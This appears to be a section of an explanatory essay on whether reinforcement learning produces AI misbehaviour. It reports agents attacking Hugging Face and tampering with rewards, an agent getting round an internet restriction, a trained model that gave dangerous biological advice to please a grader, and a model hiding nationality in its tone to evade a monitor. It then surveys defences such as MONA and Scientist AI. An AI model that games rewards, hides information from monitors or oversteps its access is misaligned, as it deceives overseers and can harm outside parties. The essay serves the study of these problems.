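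The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the method the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any success by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but took part anyway.

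Critics of RL would expect something close to this from systems that have learned to value a passing score more than the intended task. But some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. Recruiters among the agents sometimes pressured others, who had little chance of passing anyway, to volunteer. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain why they helped.

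The investigation can't settle whether RL caused any of this, because its terms excluded how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some information about how it trained the research model. The investigators also list as a limitation that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents, and one question in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* is whether misbehavior can be traced to particular RL runs.

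### Recreating the incidents

An Anthropic experiment provides more direct evidence about the cause. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) applied large-scale RL to a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's largest model lines, using 80 production environments they knew had loopholes. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if developers hadn't worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

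Qi and colleagues then put the model in simulations based on recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. The model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing them as real. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint that the training started from never made an unauthorized attack. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a "plausible risk factor" in the recent incidents.

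The model's reasoning was often strongly aimed at satisfying the grader. OpenAI calls such behavior reward-seeking, meaning that a model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that inference. This counts against Turner's expectation that ordinary RL would not produce reward-seeking spontaneously, although Qi and colleagues deliberately chose environments where cheating worked.

Other results give less support to the more extreme predictions. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current task. Cohen's argument about seizing resources applies only to agents that pursue long-term reward, which this model apparently did not. But its good behavior in ordinary tests also made the problem hard to detect.

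The starting checkpoint is a useful control, but it had received less training than the final model, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of learning to cheat from those of becoming more capable or persistent. A model trained for just as long on tasks without loopholes would help separate them.

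## Could capable systems be built with less RL or safer RL?

If rewarding the wrong things makes models behave badly, developers could try to train without reward or change what they reward. Most proposals of either kind trade some capability for safety. The loss tends to be greatest in fields where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like.

### Describing a situation to a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposes getting useful work out of a pretrained model by choosing what it predicts. Conditioning means giving the model an observation and having it predict what else one would expect to observe. For example, a prompt could describe a researcher starting a project and then ask for the report published a year later. To write the report, the model has to infer what the researcher probably did in between, which it can do without being rewarded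 for good research.

Hubinger and colleagues compare a model's training data to the output of cameras. For a language model, that output is the text that developers collect, and learning to predict it requires some model of the world behind the text. But a user can specify only what a camera would show, which may differ from what is true. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, an accurate prediction of the footage still shows the diamond. Similarly, a prompt can specify that a report looks like a careful scientist's work, but not that its conclusions are correct.

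The model also has to infer why the observation occurred, and its inference may surprise the user. For example, if a model with little information about Hubinger is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he went home to his family. If the model also had the information that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

This kind of inference makes it risky to ask for too much, because the model may conclude that an advanced AI system wrote the text it is predicting. Suppose it predicts that AI systems will write 2% of research papers in some future year. If 10% of human papers and 20% of AI papers are good, a good paper has about a 4% chance of coming from an AI system. But if one human paper in 100,000 and one AI paper in 100 is a historic breakthrough, a breakthrough has about a 95% chance of coming from an AI system. A user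 who asks for the breakthrough will probably get an imitation of such a system, whatever that system's goals are.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore aim for work only slightly beyond human ability, and suggest describing to the model situations in which people would do it. Within that range, they consider conditioning the safest known way to use such models, partly because prediction is a simple objective for a model to learn. But the predictor gets no new evidence, so it can only give its best guess at the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

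### Separating claims from facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains its data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It is meant to let users ask what is true instead of what someone would write. It could help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and support research on building more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues argue that its predictions could also be used to design experiments, so that scientific discovery would not need RL agents.

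The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the system.

The Predictor would learn from much the same text as a language model, but software would first label nearly all of it as things people have said. "Someone wrote that the Earth is flat" is true even though the Earth is round. Only direct measurements, the output of programs, and proven results would enter the data as facts. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that training would also make the Predictor assign a probability to each underlying claim. Given everything else in the data, the best explanation for posts saying the Earth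 is flat is that some people hold a false belief. A user could then ask about the shape of the Earth rather than what a person would say about it.

The effects of a prediction would never influence training, as with Byrnes's oracle. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Consequence invariance rules out RL that rewards a system for causing particular events.

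Honest predictions can still be dangerous to release, so separate software would use the Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the user sees it and how likely the same harm is if the system gives no answer. If releasing the number adds too much risk, the software withholds it.

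Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that training does not push the system toward such a pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that harm requires the Predictor to underestimate the risk in 20 separate answers, and that it has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so in each. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. If a single flaw can cause all of them, the probability could be as high as 1 in 10. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

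It also leaves out deliberate misuse and harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the data labeling must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap because the Predictor's honesty depends on the labels.

### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A model trained to classify chess moves by quality, for example, would become a chess player as soon as someone played the moves it rated highest.

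Bengio told 80,000 Hours that after building the guardrail, LawZero wants to build an agent by asking the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. He acknowledged that if developers train a policy separately from its guardrail, a clever policy could find cases where the guardrail is wrong, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. One of his remedies is for the system to estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject questions it can't answer reliably. However, uncertainty is normal in a new domain, so a cautious system might reject many of the experiments that would teach it the most.

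By late 2026, LawZero had published theory and some experiments on existing language models, but no working Scientist AI that outsiders could test. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments on the safety argument's assumptions. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero said it would use to train and evaluate the core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, and LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

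Some critics doubt that the method will work as well in practice as in theory. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, they also worry that it will arrive too late to matter because other systems are improving so quickly. A guardrail that developers could attach to those systems would partly answer the second objection, but the systems would still depend on RL as much as before.

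### Goals stated in words

Developers could also build agents from ordinary language models without much RL. The goal and the model's reasoning would both be in plain language, and software would give the model tools and return the results. Brandes considers such systems relatively safe if the underlying model has had no open-ended RL. People can read both the goal and the steps toward it, whereas a goal that RL has trained into the weights is much harder to inspect.

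A model that has learned from human writing also tends to interpret instructions as people would. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives the example of asking a coding model to remove memory leaks from a file. Deleting all the code would satisfy the request literally, but the model usually doesn't do that. Byrnes thinks the model gets this common sense from imitation, and that it therefore comes with the limits on discovery described earlier.

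A machine learning researcher who debated Brandes online agreed that readable reasoning is valuable but doubted that a model trained on web text could sustain long chains of it. He expected any highly capable reasoning system to need RL or training data from another system trained with RL.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

If some RL is unavoidable, developers can change what it rewards, for example by scoring each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on grade-school math problems. Scoring only the final answer produced about as many correct answers with less labeling. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback.

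Scoring steps does not by itself stop a model from preparing a later cheat. Ordinary RL chooses each action for the reward it brings now plus all the rewards expected later, so an early step can earn credit for making the final score easier to manipulate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that connection. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action to maximize:

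immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The RL algorithm itself does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9 because both are correct. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary RL trains the model on the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests.

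Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, training one version with ordinary RL and another with MONA and giving both the same feedback. The ordinary RL version learned to write tests that were easy to pass and got high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version got lower rewards but wrote better programs.

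In another experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and its score was about the best possible without knowing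 the nationality.

The last environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole, and a camera that ended the game when it detected a block falling in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one block, which was the intended solution. It could still learn the task when Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, though it had to look further ahead to perform well when the approval was very inaccurate.

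### What MONA gives up

MONA prevents only cheating that takes several steps. A model can still copy a test's expected outputs into its code in a single step, or give an overseer the answer they want to hear. Developers therefore need steps small enough to evaluate reliably. MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat that comes from RL, so a model that already tended to cheat for another reason could still do so.

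The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read the rewritten applications and based the approval on its decisions. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

This restriction matters a lot for new domains. In the six-square game, an agent on square 2 that considers only its next reward will move left and take 1 point. An overseer has reason to approve each move to the right only if they know about the 10 points. So MONA can teach a model to carry out plans whose value people can foresee, but it can't easily teach plans whose value people discover only from the results. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts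 at the time.

They still expect the method to allow strongly superhuman performance, because judging a plan is often easier than coming up with one. They do not recommend it for current systems, where monitoring can catch most cheating and the possible harm is limited. Developers could also let the algorithm look a few steps ahead. In the grid experiment, this improved performance but also made cheating more likely.

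Byrnes is more pessimistic about systems whose goals don't include future results. He thinks that even if developers built one, it wouldn't accomplish much, and a less cautious competitor would overtake it. He and Farquhar's team disagree about how much a system can achieve if it pursues only what someone approves of in advance, and results from the three small environments can't settle the disagreement.

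### Designing better reward functions

Programmers of the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would have to write a reward function, the code that determines what counts as rewarding. He thinks that if they got it wrong, the system would be indifferent to human welfare. He says nobody knows how to get it right, and he wants reward-function design to become its own research field.

RL researchers have mostly studied how to maximize a reward, not which reward to use. Byrnes lists a few existing ideas, including curiosity, extra rewards for progress toward a goal (reward shaping), and inverse RL, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior. He also believes that compassion and a sense of justice come from the brain's reward function, and he wants to learn how the brain's innate drives give rise to them.

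Developers can now correct a bad reward by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan around being switched off, for instance by hiding its goals. Developers would therefore need a good enough reward function before an agent reached that level.

Unlike MONA, this approach doesn't require people to foresee which plans are good, so in principle a system could still discover new ones. Byrnes notes that people care about both results and acting decently, and human societies still developed science. This is evidence that a suitable mixture of motives can exist, but it doesn't show developers how to create one, and a system's values could still differ from what its designers intended.

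### Would less RL require a smarter model?

In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a developer who uses less RL may need a much smarter model to get the same useful work done. This is a problem because he thinks much of the danger depends on how smart the model is. He expected the conditioning approach to need a dramatically smarter model than ordinary RL.

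The following table uses invented numbers, and assumes for simplicity that usefulness is underlying ability multiplied by the share of it that the system can apply to a task:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| RL | None | RL on steps that people can evaluate |
| Underlying ability | 100 | 50 |
| Share applied to the task | 40% | 80% |
| Usefulness | 40 | 40 |

The two systems are equally useful, but System A has twice the underlying ability. If that ability is the main source of danger, System B is safer even though its developers used reward.

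Greenblatt also points out that any method of building useful systems would have to teach some of what RL teaches, such as competent action and an awareness of their own abilities. He therefore cares more about the kind of RL than the amount. He would avoid RL that teaches strategies people wouldn't think of or can't understand, and RL that rewards results a model can fake and fairly often does. He worries less about people rating a whole attempt by how good it looks. He guesses that developers will do too much of the dangerous kinds and too little careful scoring of individual steps, because enlarging a model is easier than paying for so much expert labor.

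The researcher who debated Brandes illustrated a similar point with arithmetic. Suppose a large model learns through fine-tuning to give the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. It answers 3 immediately, and nobody can see how. A smaller model can't answer immediately, but it learns through RL to work step by step until it is just as accurate. People can read the smaller model's steps and check whether it really does the arithmetic.

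This advantage lasts only while the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. Ordinary RL could undermine that, since in the loan experiment it taught a model to pass information through text that looked innocent.

Brandes replies that developers should first keep AI below a dangerous level of capability and then choose the safest way to build a system within that limit, rather than start by holding usefulness fixed. If the limit on underlying ability were 50, a developer who followed Brandes would build a model with an ability of 50, leave out capability-increasing RL, and accept a usefulness of 20. Brandes sees weaker systems as an advantage because he thinks society would benefit from slower progress.

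His answer is convincing if someone can enforce the limit. If no one can, Greenblatt's comparison is closer to the choice developers face, because customers will want a usefulness of 40 and some developer will supply it.

An advance in training without RL could also backfire. *Is SGD capabilities research positive?*, a question on a discussion forum, asks whether better ways to teach chat and reasoning without RL would make AI safer, and acknowledges that they would almost certainly make models more capable too. Nothing would then stop another developer from adding RL. If System A were given the same training as System B and could then also apply 80% of its ability, its usefulness would rise from 40 to 80. This is a realistic worry because models with better pretraining tend to gain more from RL, as the scaling results described earlier show.

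### What developers did in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led two developers to interrupt some of their RL. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios (August 2026), OpenAI paused the RL meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

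In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier RL runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Developers would have to explain in advance why a training run should not produce dangerous behavior.

That month OpenAI had to stop another training run after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. The company then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause covered much more than RL, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about what its agents could do with tools as well as how they had learned to do it.

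Neither company announced a plan to replace RL. OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks, and Anthropic singled out the riskier environments instead of stopping all of its RL. Both acted as though RL was too valuable to abandon but could be made safer, which is closer to Greenblatt's position than to Brandes's. Their behavior doesn't show how capable their models would be without RL. Competition gives each company a reason to continue even if the benefit is modest, and a pause of a few weeks is too short to measure what a developer would lose by giving it up.
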